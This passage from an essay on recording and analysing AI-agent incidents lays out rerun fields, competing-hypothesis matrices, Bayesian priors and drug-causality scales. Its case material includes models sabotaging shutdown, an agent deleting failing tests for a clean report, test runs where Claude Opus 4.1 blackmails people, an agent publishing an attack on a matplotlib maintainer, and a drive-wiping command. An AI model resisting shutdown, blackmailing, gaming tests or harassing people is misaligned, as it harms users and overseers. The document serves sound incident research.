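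Google DeepMind's reruns are strong evidence against a robust survival drive in this environment, but weaker evidence that the models had misunderstood anything. A model that understood the first instruction perfectly but ranked the math problems above it would also start complying once told which came first. This pattern corresponds to the forbidden-means column in the billing table. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance instruction, its chain of thought mentioned finishing its task or at least saving its progress, which also fits this reading. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post made much the same objection, arguing that the models see that shutdown would interfere with their task but give explicit instructions more weight.

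Letting the models finish the task before shutdown also doesn't show whether they misunderstood the instruction or overrode it, because it removes both the ambiguity in the instruction and the reason to override it. Asking the models in a separate session what the original instruction required would have been more useful. If they had answered that it required them to accept shutdown with the problems unfinished, misunderstanding would be an unlikely cause.

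### What a rerun entry needs

The dispute shows how little a bare percentage means. A rerun entry needs at least these fields:

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, with the agent software and its settings |
| Starting state | The restored messages, files and memory, and anything simulated |
| What was changed | The exact new text and its position, the altered file, or "nothing" |
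| Behavior counted | The rule for deciding that a run shows the behavior |
| Number of runs | The total for this condition, fixed beforehand |
| Recurrence rate | The count and its 95% interval or upper bound |
| Other changes tried | Every variant, including those without effect |

The entry should include the settings and the counting rule because both can greatly affect the result. When Schlatter and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from medium to high, its rate of sabotage more than doubled. Google DeepMind counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. In the first row of Google DeepMind's results, Gemini complied in 7% of runs, but in many of the other 93% it tried to submit answers early or save them rather than sabotage the shutdown.

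The last field guards against cherry-picking. An investigator who tries thirty rewordings will probably find one that stops the deletion, and if the record listed only that one, the cause would look better established than it is.

The number of runs limits what a negative result can show. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no deletions in 20 independent runs is (1 − p)^20. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

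p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

An agent that never deletes the files in 20 reruns could still delete them in about 14% of sessions. That upper bound falls to about 3% after 100 runs without a deletion, and to 0.3% after 1,000. Kimi K2 Thinking's workaround, which has a rate of 13%, would not appear in any of 20 runs about 6% of the time.

Comparisons need even more runs. Suppose the agent deletes the files in 12 of 20 unchanged runs and in 6 of 20 with the instruction restored. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that large would arise about 11% of the time if restoring the instruction had no effect. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) also use 20 runs per model in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They consider that enough to show that a behavior recurs, but not to rank models by how often it does.

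The entry should also separate the measurement from its interpretation, as Sidhu and colleagues' template separates an event from its explanation. Anthropic does this in an automated system that finds unexpected behaviors in transcripts and tests them by editing the prompt. Each investigation produces an explanation and a set of experiments with measured outcomes, and only the outcomes are used as evaluation labels. For the billing event, the measurement would be "deletions fell from 12 of 20 to 6 of 20 when the instruction was repeated", and the interpretation would be that the AI had forgotten the instruction.

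### When a rerun is impossible or misleading

Rerunning the system requires material that many people never save. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum. Even these may not be enough if the agent used live services, in which case a language model might have to simulate their responses. For Yue's OpenClaw agent, an investigator would need the large inbox and the summary that compaction produced. A small inbox like her test one would be inadequate because it might never trigger compaction. Shortened reconstructions tend to remove the conditions under which an agent forgets.

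The provider may also have retired the model version involved in the incident. A rerun on its successor tests only the successor, and a clean result may just mean that the provider has fixed the fault. The coder should then enter "original version unavailable", since "did not recur" would count as evidence about the original model, which was not rerun.

Models may also notice that a reconstruction is artificial. In Google DeepMind's runs without an advance instruction, Gemini considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of non-compliant cases. With the instruction, the share rose to 89%, but there were far fewer non-compliant cases. Such suspicion can produce the behavior as well as suppress it, so recurrence in an artificial setting isn't automatically confirmation. *Why did my model do that?* distinguishes a model that merely notices a simulation from one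 that works out what is being tested and adjusts. In the funding-email runs, voiced suspicion made almost no difference to the results. An investigator can likewise compare runs with and without voiced suspicion, and can check whether the agent voiced any in the original log.

Tidying the environment before the first rerun can also mislead investigators, so that rerun should keep every leftover instruction, including any "be proactive" line like the ones Yue looked for. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* advises researchers to avoid conflicting directives and nudges, because an investigation may find only those and not the model's motives. In a real incident, though, they may be the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs, but in only 18% after researchers removed one instruction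 urging it to consider its ability to continue pursuing its goals. If that line had been in a deployer's system prompt, an investigator who removed it before the first rerun would have deleted the most useful piece of evidence.

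## Scoring the evidence against rival explanations

Most coders will never rerun the system whose failure they are recording. They have to choose an explanation based on a log or a few screenshots, which usually fit several explanations. A single cause field makes this harder because it lets coders settle on the first explanation that comes to mind once they find something that supports it.

Suppose a coder suspects that the billing agent wanted a clean test report. The log shows that the agent deleted exactly the eleven tests that failed, that the report was then clean, and that the agent's summary left out the deletion. These facts fit the suspicion, but they would also fit an agent that wrongly believed the failing tests were obsolete and didn't think their removal worth mentioning. A record with one label and a list of supporting facts would look well founded, but readers couldn't tell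 whether the coder had considered the other explanation.

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), the CIA analyst Richards Heuer wrote that intelligence analysts often pick the likeliest answer by intuition, check whether the evidence supports it, and look no further if it does. Experiments in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* support part of this account, finding that participants' existing beliefs significantly affected how they assessed new evidence. A coder who reads the headline "rogue AI deletes files" before opening the log may be biased in much the same way.

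Heuer's remedy is a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The coder assesses how well one item of evidence fits each explanation before going on to the next item. Heuer compares evidence that fits every explanation to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. The missing files are evidence of that kind, because every explanation of the billing event predicts them.

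### A fixed list of explanations

Records are comparable only if every coder uses the same columns in the matrix. The list below adds causes outside the agent to the four explanations of the billing event. "Operator" means the person or organization that sets up and runs the system.

| Explanation | Definition | How it could apply to the billing event |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | The model had the instruction in its context window but took it to mean something else | It thought "tests" covered only the top level of the folder |
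| Lost context | An instruction or fact that the model once had was no longer in its context window | Compaction dropped the opening message |
| Missing knowledge or skill | The system, including the software around the model, lacked a fact it never had or carried out a step wrongly | It meant to empty a temporary folder and wrote the wrong path |
| Outside manipulation | Someone without authority over the system put instructions or false information where the agent would read them | A comment in a downloaded library told agents to delete the tests |
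| Behavior requested by the operator | Someone with authority asked for the behavior, in a message or in standing instructions | The company's settings told the agent to remove failing tests |
| Forbidden means to the assigned goal | The agent had the rule in view and broke it to reach the outcome it had been assigned | The program would not build while the files existed |
| Pursuit of an unassigned goal | The agent worked toward an outcome that neither an authorized person nor an attacker had given it | It wanted a clean report, not a repaired program |
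| Undetermined | The evidence leaves two or more explanations standing | The log fits both a misreading and a forgotten instruction |

The matrix has no column for "undetermined" because it is a result, not a rival explanation. A coder who enters "undetermined" should also list the explanations that remain. An engineer who reads "undetermined between misread instruction and lost context" can still conclude that the agent probably had no goal of its own.

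Heuer recommends that a group of analysts brainstorm hypotheses for each new problem, because people are poor at thinking of them all. A fixed list lets analysts brainstorm once for all records. Heuer also warns that more than seven hypotheses may be unmanageable, and this list has seven, not counting "undetermined". But some incident will eventually have a cause that isn't on the list, so the schema needs a free-text entry for other explanations.

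The list covers only why the system acted as it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes a longer chain, in which the way developers built an agent and the conditions in which it worked lead to errors of observation, understanding, decision or execution. For example, an agent may fail to fix a bug because the software around it did not show it all the error messages. The recorded explanation would be "missing knowledge", but the software needs the repair. A separate field for contributing factors can hold this kind of detail, as well as missing backups and overly broad permissions.

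An incident can also need more than one matrix. For Yue's OpenClaw agent, one matrix could cover why the deletions started and another why they continued, so that evidence about one question would not settle the other.

### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out the full procedure, which analysts usually call ACH. It would apply to the billing event as follows.

1. List the explanations. The fixed list supplies them.
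2. List the evidence for and against each one, including assumptions and things that are absent. The coder asks what should be in the log if the explanation were true. If the agent was working around a build error, for instance, the log should contain the error.
3. Fill in the matrix one row at a time, marking each item as consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each explanation.
4. Refine the matrix. The coder rewords unclear explanations, removes evidence that fits all of them equally well, and keeps a separate list of what was removed.
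5. Work down the columns and try to disprove each explanation. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely, although Heuer calls this a rough ranking because some items matter more than others.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or misleading. If everything rests on the claim that the agent deleted only failing tests, the coder should check the backup.
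7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the winner.
8. Name future observations that would change the conclusion, such as a rerun in which different tests fail.

Steps 2 and 5 depend on distinguishing an unproven explanation, which nothing supports, from a disproved one, which something contradicts. This distinction matters a great deal for concealment. Heuer's example is India's 1998 nuclear tests, before which American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. He suggests that before writing "there is no evidence that", an analyst should ask whether evidence would be visible if the hypothesis were true. A coder with one screenshot could not expect to see an instruction planted in a file the agent read an hour earlier. Outside manipulation is then unproven, and the coder should leave it in the matrix until someone has searched everything the agent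 read.

### Experiments on the method

Controlled experiments have not supported Heuer's description of ACH as a proven process. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to two groups. One group received a half-day of training in ACH and was told to use it. The other was trained only after the experiment and could work as it liked.

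Each analyst judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (its base rate) and how common each of twelve characteristics was in each tribe. The task therefore had a correct answer under Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Assuming the characteristics were independent within each tribe, the man was most likely a Conda (46%), followed by Dengo (31%), Bango (15%) and Acanda (8%).

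| Result | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 (36%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 (12%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Considered which evidence was diagnostic | 20 of 25 (80%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 (60%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 (4%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own analysis | 16 of 25 (64%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |

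The denominators vary because some untrained analysts left too little written work to assess. Training clearly changed what the analysts did, but it made almost no difference to how many found the right tribe. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also tested ACH as analysts use it, which differs slightly from Heuer's version. Only five of the trained analysts based their choice solely on inconsistent evidence, as the training required. Most weighed both consistent and inconsistent evidence, which Dhami and colleagues consider the better strategy because it wastes less information.

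Neglecting base rates would be the most serious fault in an incident database. In this task, the evidence raised the probability of Conda from 30% to 46% and of Acanda from 5% to 8%, so it supported the two tribes about equally. Conda was a much better answer only because that tribe was six times as large. A coder who ignores how often each cause occurs could similarly choose a rare explanation because it happens to fit the log well.

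Karvetski and Mandel (2020) tried a more realistic task in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. Their 227 participants, Canadian graduates recruited online, judged six criminal cases from vaguely worded probabilities and informants of varying reliability. The cases had no answer key, so they tested whether each person's judgments were coherent, for example whether the probabilities of two opposite hypotheses added up to 100%. The ACH group did no better than the control group on any of these tests. It also tended to treat evidence that favored neither hypothesis as if it favored one.

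Earlier results are mixed at best. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment with 24 people in which ACH reduced confirmation bias only in those without analytic experience. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) compared ACH with a procedure based on Bayes's theorem and found that neither method improved accuracy or handled correlated evidence well, so replacing Heuer's marks with probabilities doesn't guarantee better answers.

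None of these experiments involved AI incidents. Analysts in the British one received all the hypotheses at the start, so it could not show whether a fixed list stops people from overlooking an explanation, which is the main reason to include one in a schema. The matrix also records each judgment, so a second coder can see which cells they would fill in differently. Those are good reasons to keep the rows and columns, but the experiments give little reason to keep the rule of counting inconsistencies, and they suggest that base rates need their own field.

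### The arithmetic of an indicator

Heuer offers a numerical version of the matrix that is also less vague than "consistent". For each cell, the coder asks how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true. Dividing that probability under one explanation by the probability under its rivals gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favors that explanation. The other ingredient is the prior, the probability of the explanation before anyone looks at the evidence. Bayes's theorem combines them:

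posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 5% of reported file deletions by coding agents come from an unassigned goal, so the initial odds are 5 to 95. The log shows that the agent deleted exactly the tests that failed, which is six times as likely under an unassigned goal as under the other explanations. Multiplying the odds by six gives 30 to 95, a probability of 30/125, or 24%.

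The log also shows that the agent changed the test software's settings to skip a twelfth failing test. If this indicator is independent and four times as likely under an unassigned goal as under the other six explanations, the odds of an unassigned goal become 120 to 95, which is a probability of 120/215, or 56%. The table gives the full calculation, using invented figures. For simplicity, it assumes that the other six explanations predict each indicator equally well.

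| Explanation | Prior | After the first indicator | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | 25% | 20% | 12% |
| Lost context | 35% | 28% | 16% |
| Missing knowledge or skill | 20% | 16% | 9% |
| Outside manipulation | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Behavior requested by the operator | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Forbidden means | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| Unassigned goal | 5% | 24% | 56% |

The first indicator makes an unassigned goal almost five times as probable, but lost context is still more likely. A coder who labeled such records "unassigned goal" from that indicator alone would be wrong about three times in four. Even with two strong indicators, there is a 44% chance of some other cause.

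### Indicators from the same transcript

The jump from 24% to 56% is valid only if the indicators are independent given the explanation, and they probably aren't. An agent that believed failing tests were obsolete would delete the eleven and skip the twelfth for the same reason. Once the coder knows about the deletion, the changed setting is not very surprising under that explanation either. If the changed setting is only 1.5 times as likely under an unassigned goal, the odds are 45 to 95 and the probability rises only to 32%. If it adds no evidence, the probability stays at 24%.

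Indicators in one transcript often share a source. A single false belief can produce a dozen suspicious actions, and the agent's reasoning, final report and later apology may all draw on the same mistaken summary. If the evidence comes from a social media post, one alarmed user also chose every screenshot.

Karvetski and Mandel report that Karvetski and colleagues found ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and that making the redundancy more visible strengthened the tendency. Telling coders to "consider whether the indicators are independent" is therefore unlikely to be enough. A firmer rule would have coders group all indicators that one mistake could explain and give the group a single likelihood ratio. Evidence from elsewhere, such as a rerun or the operating system's record of deletions, could form a separate group.

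### Where a prior could come from

The prior matters as much as the indicators. If we again assume that the same two indicators are independent, they raise a prior of 1% to 20% and a prior of 20% to 86%.

Counts from incident databases are not base rates. The Loss of Control Observatory's 698 incidents are about 0.4% of the 183,420 posts its stronger model processed, but those posts had already been selected for signs of trouble. Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose X partly because many of its users deploy AI professionally or are interested in AI safety, so its posts don't represent AI use in general either. Estimating base rates from database labels would also be circular, because the labels already contain earlier coders' guesses.

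Incidents investigated with full logs would be much better. The relevant number is the share of reported deletions by similar agents that had each cause. Few such investigations are public, and companies may investigate the strangest cases first, which would make rare causes look more common than they are. Benchmarks can fill part of the gap by measuring how often a model overrides a rule in its context, but they tend to use tasks that pressure the model to break the rule.

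Until better figures exist, a database could set one prior for each broad type of incident, publish it, and store it separately from the likelihood ratios. A reader who thinks a prior of 5% is too high could then substitute 1% without recoding the evidence. Coders should enter likelihood ratios in broad bands, such as "two to five times", because they can't justify choosing 3.8 over 4.1.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

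In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a contribution from an OpenClaw agent because the project had reserved that task for people. By Shambaugh's account, the agent researched his contribution history and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. The agent posted a link to it under its rejected code and later published an apology.

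The agent's anonymous operator wrote afterward that they had set it up to fix bugs in scientific software and had encouraged it to blog. They denied asking for the attack or reading it before publication. None of the standing instructions they released called for an attack, though one was not to stand down when the agent was right and another was not to be an asshole.

In the matrix, "+" marks evidence we would expect if an explanation were true, "−" marks evidence we would not expect, and "0" marks evidence with little bearing on the explanation.

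| Evidence | Misread | Lost context | Knowledge or skill | Manipulation | Operator request | Forbidden means | Unassigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack followed the rejection and targeted the person responsible | 0 | 0 | 0 | − | + | + | + |
| The agent researched its target and built a case | 0 | 0 | − | 0 | + | + | + |
| The instructions said not to stand down | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | 0 |
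| The instructions said not to be an asshole | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | − | + | 0 |
| The operator denied asking for the attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Weak − | 0 | 0 |

The matrix omits the apology because an agent might apologize under any of these explanations. The operator's denial is nearly as uninformative, because an operator who had ordered the attack would have an obvious motive to deny it. Heuer's worked example, which asks whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993, includes a similar item. He marks Saddam Hussein's public statement as consistent with every hypothesis, because Saddam might have said the same thing whatever he planned.

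A slip is unlikely, since researching Shambaugh and writing an argument against him takes many steps. It is harder to dismiss the possibilities that the agent read "don't stand down" as permission to attack its critics, or that the operator sent a message nobody else has seen. The agent was pursuing its assigned goal by forbidden means if it meant the post to pressure Shambaugh into accepting its code, but an unassigned goal if it meant to punish him or defend its reputation. The link under the rejected code is consistent with either purpose.

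A misreading, lost context, forbidden means and an unassigned goal level each have zero minuses. Lost context has none only because there is a lack of evidence about what the model had in view, so the count shouldn't decide the label. The coder should enter "undetermined" and list the explanations that remain.

The evidence doesn't show what passed through the agent's session between the rejection and the blog post. If the operator sent a message telling the agent to hit back, the entry would change to "behavior requested by the operator." If there was no such message, and the agent had the rule about its conduct in view and planned to use the post to get its code reconsidered, the best entry would be "forbidden means." If the agent had given up on the code and planned to damage Shambaugh's reputation, that would favor "unassigned goal." A rerun without the line about not standing down could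 show how much that line contributed, whichever entry the coder chose.

### Antigravity and the D: drive

The deletion by Google's coding tool Antigravity in late 2025 is easier to score. The user had turned on a mode that let the agent run commands without his approval, and he wrote that he had asked it to clear his project's cache. The agent ran a Windows command for removing folders, with an option that skips confirmation, and the contents of his D: drive disappeared. When he asked whether he had given it permission to delete everything on the drive, the agent replied that he had not, and that its command appeared to have targeted the root of the drive instead of the project folder.

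| Evidence | Misread | Lost context | Knowledge or skill | Manipulation | Operator request | Forbidden means | Unassigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asked for a folder to be cleared, and the agent ran a command that clears folders | + | 0 | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | − |
| The command reached the whole drive | + | 0 | + | 0 | − | 0 | 0 |
| Emptying the drive served no visible outcome | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | 0 | − | − |
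| The user described no refusal or obstacle before the deletion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | − | 0 |
| The agent said that it had hit the wrong target | Weak − | 0 | Weak + | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Missing knowledge or skill explains the evidence best. The agent chose the right kind of command but applied it to the wrong place, and nobody has suggested a goal that losing the whole drive would have served. This conclusion depends little on the agent's own explanation, which it gave afterward in answer to a leading question. No evidence counts against outside manipulation, but it remains unproven, and a planted instruction would have to be in something the agent had read.

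Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the event as a misinterpreted instruction, which would be a different entry on the list. Seeing the exact command, both as the model wrote it and as Windows ran it, would help decide between the two entries. If the model wrote the path of the cache folder and a misplaced quotation mark or a software fault cut it short, the entry should be missing knowledge or skill. If the model wrote the root of the drive, the coder would need the steps before the command. Those steps might show that the model took "the cache" to mean everything on the drive, which would be a misreading of the request, or that it had just named the correct folder, which would make the command a slip. Both are capability failures, so a coder could already record a capability failure and leave the choice between the two entries open.

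## Recording how confident the coder is

A coder who enters "missing knowledge or skill" for the Antigravity deletion must also record a confidence level, which is how firmly the evidence supports the label. If the form has only one box for confidence, "medium" could mean that the coder had only the user's account, that a misreading was almost as likely, or that the coder didn't trust their own estimate. Better evidence would help with the first problem but might not help with the others.

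### Four fields instead of one box

| Field | What it covers | What the coder enters |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence quality | How complete and trustworthy the evidence is | Description only, screenshots, partial log or full log, plus any reruns |
| Probability | How likely each explanation is | A percentage for each explanation |
| Range | How sure the coder is of that percentage | The lowest and highest figures the coder would defend |
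| Assessment status | Whether anyone examined the question, and with what result | Answered, unknown, cannot be assessed from this source, or not assessed |

Good evidence doesn't always make one explanation probable. A complete log might show that the billing agent had the instruction in view, yet leave it about equally likely that the agent misread the instruction or knowingly used forbidden means. But one authentic screenshot of the operator's settings could make "behavior requested by the operator" very probable if the settings included an instruction to remove failing tests.

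The range needs its own field because even a full log of a session leaves doubt about how common such goals are in general. With both indicators from the earlier calculation, a coder who thinks 5% is the best prior but could defend anything from 1% to 20% should enter 56%, with a range of 20% to 86%.

Recording a percentage for every explanation also prevents a counting error. After the first indicator alone, lost context was at 28% and an unassigned goal at 24%. If 100 records had these percentages and coders entered only the most likely explanation, the database would show 100 cases of lost context and no unassigned goals. If the percentages were right, about 24 of those cases would involve an unassigned goal.

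The last field separates three kinds of missing answer. "Not assessed" means nobody has examined the question. "Cannot be assessed from this source" means a coder tried, but the source could not have contained the answer, as when a screenshot of an empty folder is the only evidence of what the agent had in view. "Unknown" means the coder had evidence that might have settled the question but didn't. It corresponds to "undetermined" in the cause field.

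Blank fields hide these differences. Suppose that in a database of 1,000 records, 30 list an unassigned goal as the cause, 270 list another cause, and 700 leave the cause blank. Unassigned goals make up 10% of the records that list a cause, but only 3% of all records. Anyone who reads a blank as "no" will report 3%. Neither GMF's "known" and "potential" labels nor the "known", "estimated" and "unknown" options in Sidhu and colleagues' template would prevent this.

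The coder should also record whether the missing evidence still exists. Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that is unavailable to an editor from information that nobody can obtain, for example because someone destroyed the logs. An editor can request a log that a company still holds, but should stop waiting for one that no longer exists.

### The WHO-UMC categories

People who monitor drug safety have a similar problem. If a patient develops a rash after taking a drug, the cause may be the drug, an illness or another medicine. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre and national centers in an international drug-monitoring program developed six categories for such cases. The centre's *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment* sets them out, and the table summarizes the criteria.

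| Category | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing and response to stopping the drug; no other disease or drug can explain the event; the event is a specific, recognized reaction; it returns on restarting the drug, if that test is necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable timing and response to stopping the drug; other causes are unlikely; no restart needed |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another disease or drug could also explain the event; information about stopping may be missing or unclear |
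| Unlikely | The timing makes a connection improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | A proper assessment needs more data, or assessors are already examining more |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or verify it |

Doctors can stop the drug and see whether the patient improves, but many patients would have improved anyway. If the reaction returns when the patient restarts the drug, coincidence is much less likely. But doctors can rarely justify restarting a drug that may have harmed someone. Even when the reaction returns, the case is "certain" only if the event is also a specific, recognized reaction, such as a severe allergic reaction immediately after a drug the patient has taken before.

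The distinction between "conditional" and "unassessable" is worth copying because it separates cases where evidence is still pending from cases where it will never arrive. *Use of case reports and the Adverse Event Reporting System* compares this scale with two others that have neither category.

The rest of the scale has the same problem as a single confidence box. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre describes the scale as a combined assessment of the clinical case and the quality of its documentation. "Possible" can therefore describe a thoroughly documented case with two equally good explanations, or one where nobody recorded what happened after the patient stopped the drug. Resolving the first case requires a better way to tell the explanations apart, while resolving the second may only require a call to the doctor.

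### The Naranjo questionnaire

The Naranjo questionnaire, published in 1981, replaces this overall judgment with ten questions. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment Tool* (Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues, 2011) lists the points for each answer. "Don't know" always scores 0.

| Question, shortened | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
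| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did the patient improve after stopping the drug or taking a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could other causes alone explain the reaction? | −1 | +2 |
| Did the reaction return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| Did tests find a toxic concentration of the drug? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 |
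| Did the patient react similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Suppose a rash follows the drug (+2), matches earlier conclusive reports (+1), clears after the patient stops (+1), and has no other plausible cause (+2), while the other answers add nothing. The total is 6, or "probable". If the assessor doesn't know whether there was another cause, the total falls to 4. If there definitely was one, it falls to 3. Both totals count as "possible", so the category doesn't show whether the assessor found another cause or didn't know if there was one.

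Ten answers of "don't know" add up to 0, which is rated "doubtful", as though there were evidence that the drug did not cause the reaction. Gallagher and colleagues found that unknown answers could artificially lower a score. Their investigators unanimously considered some reactions definite, including repeated fevers with low white-cell counts during chemotherapy, but the totals did not reach the 9 points required for that rating. Gallagher and colleagues also point out that nobody had justified the weights.

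A points system for AI incidents could make the same mistake by scoring "not visible" as zero when adding up points toward a threshold. The likelihood-ratio calculation leaves the odds unchanged when an indicator is missing, which is better if its absence is uninformative. Readers would still need the status field to tell whether a 5% estimate stayed the same because indicators were missing or remained at 5% after a thorough search.

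### How well drug assessors agree

Gallagher and colleagues designed the Liverpool tool, a flowchart, to replace the Naranjo questionnaire. Seven investigators tried both on two sets of 40 cases. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) compared the Liverpool tool with the WHO-UMC scale. Four experienced assessors judged 48 cases, and on each case two of them used one method and the other two used the second. In *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017), a hospital pharmacist and three pharmacy students assessed 44 cases with ten methods, including all three in the table.

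| Kappa across all assessors | WHO-UMC | Naranjo | Liverpool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher and colleagues, first 40 cases | – | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Gallagher and colleagues, 40 new cases | – | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Mouton and colleagues, 48 cases | 0.61 | – | 0.27 |
| Varallo and colleagues, 44 cases | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the cases, assessors and calculations differed. The estimates are also uncertain. In Varallo and colleagues' study, the 95% interval is 0.10 to 0.53 for WHO-UMC and 0.08 to 0.39 for Naranjo, so the study alone is weak evidence that WHO-UMC is more reliable. But neither comparison gives a reason to think that more detailed questions always produce more agreement.

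Agreement was often higher when a tool's designers tested it than when others did. According to Mouton and colleagues, Naranjo's team reported kappas of 0.21 to 0.37 without the questionnaire and 0.69 to 0.86 with it, but two later comparisons found similar agreement either way. Mouton and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the Liverpool designers' result, perhaps partly because their assessors were new to the flowchart. Before publishing a kappa as evidence that a schema works, a database's maintainers should have the schema tested by coders who did not help design it.

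Much of the disagreement over the Liverpool tool came from two questions: how probable it was that an underlying disease caused the event, and whether objective evidence supported the supposed mechanism. Both required judgment, and pharmacists answered them differently from doctors. The equivalent for an AI incident would be "How likely is it that the agent misread the instruction?" A software engineer and a safety researcher might well answer that differently, but they should find it easier to agree on whether the model received the instruction before the deletion.

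Mouton and colleagues also give some support for an explicit "cannot be assessed" value. With WHO-UMC, when one assessor called a case unassessable, the other did too 77% of the time. The Liverpool flowchart has no such category, so the researchers applied one themselves when assessors got stuck or couldn't choose, and the matching figure was 29%. These percentages come from 13 and 7 ratings, but they suggest that coders can recognize inadequate evidence when a form lets them record it.

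### Likelihood and confidence in ICD 203

American intelligence agencies separate the probability of an event from confidence in the judgment. Their rule is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) defines seven bands of likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
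| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts may also state a confidence level, but not in the same sentence as a likelihood. For the billing event, an analyst might write: "The agent's deletion was likely a capability failure. We have low confidence in this judgment because we have not seen what was in the agent's context window."

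The percentages matter because people interpret the same words very differently. Heuer describes an experiment in which 23 NATO officers put a percentage on sentences that differed only in their probability term. They broadly agreed on "better than even" but varied widely on many other terms. He also recounts that the CIA's Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" that Yugoslavia would be attacked in 1951. They had all agreed to the phrase, but their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. If coders of AI incidents differed in the same way over "possible misalignment", two databases could publish the same label for very different judgments, so the number should always appear beside the word.

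ICD 203 is less successful with confidence. A critique from the National Intelligence University (2024), based on information up to April 2019, found that the directive had never defined confidence levels. Most agencies used "high", "moderate" and "low" but disagreed on the criteria. All emphasized source quality, and some also considered assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most reports seemed to default to "moderate". Senior readers were confused when likelihood and confidence appeared together, even in separate sentences.

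According to the critique, part of the difficulty is that the same factors affect both measures. The critique describes it as nonsensical to say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then express low confidence in that judgment, because evidence too weak to support confidence is also too weak to support "almost certainly". A coder who entered a 97% probability of an unassigned goal with a range of 30% to 99% would expose the same contradiction, and a reviewer could ask which figure was wrong.

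Another coder can reproduce the range by repeating the calculation with the stated priors and likelihood ratios, which isn't possible with a label like "moderate". The probability may still be inaccurate, and giving it to two decimal places would make it look more precise than it is. The coder records evidence quality in a separate field. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried a similar system in 1976, with percentages for the probability that a judgment was valid and letters for the analyst's confidence in the sources, but later discontinued the experiment.

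### What carries over to AI incidents

The test of stopping and restarting works well for AI systems, and is often easier to run on them than on a patient. An investigator who has restored the billing agent's instruction to the context window can remove it again and see whether the deletions return. Running the test on copied files harms nobody, and the investigator can repeat it enough times to measure how often the deletions occur. But the investigator has to recreate the original system, and Paeth and colleagues note that users can customize parts of a system or connect it to others, so even its developer may not know the exact configuration.

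The criteria for "certain" transfer less well to AI incidents. Few actions by an AI agent point to one cause as clearly as an immediate allergic reaction does. A coder should rarely put the probability of an unassigned goal above 95% from one log, without a rerun that moves the proxy.

People coding AI incidents also have much less background knowledge to draw on than people assessing drug reactions. Drug assessors add a point on the Naranjo scale if there are earlier conclusive reports of the reaction, and for many drugs they can look up how often a particular reaction occurs. There is no agreed rate at which coding agents pursue goals that no one assigned. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether repeated failures should count as one incident or many, and they find no widely adopted system for recording near misses.

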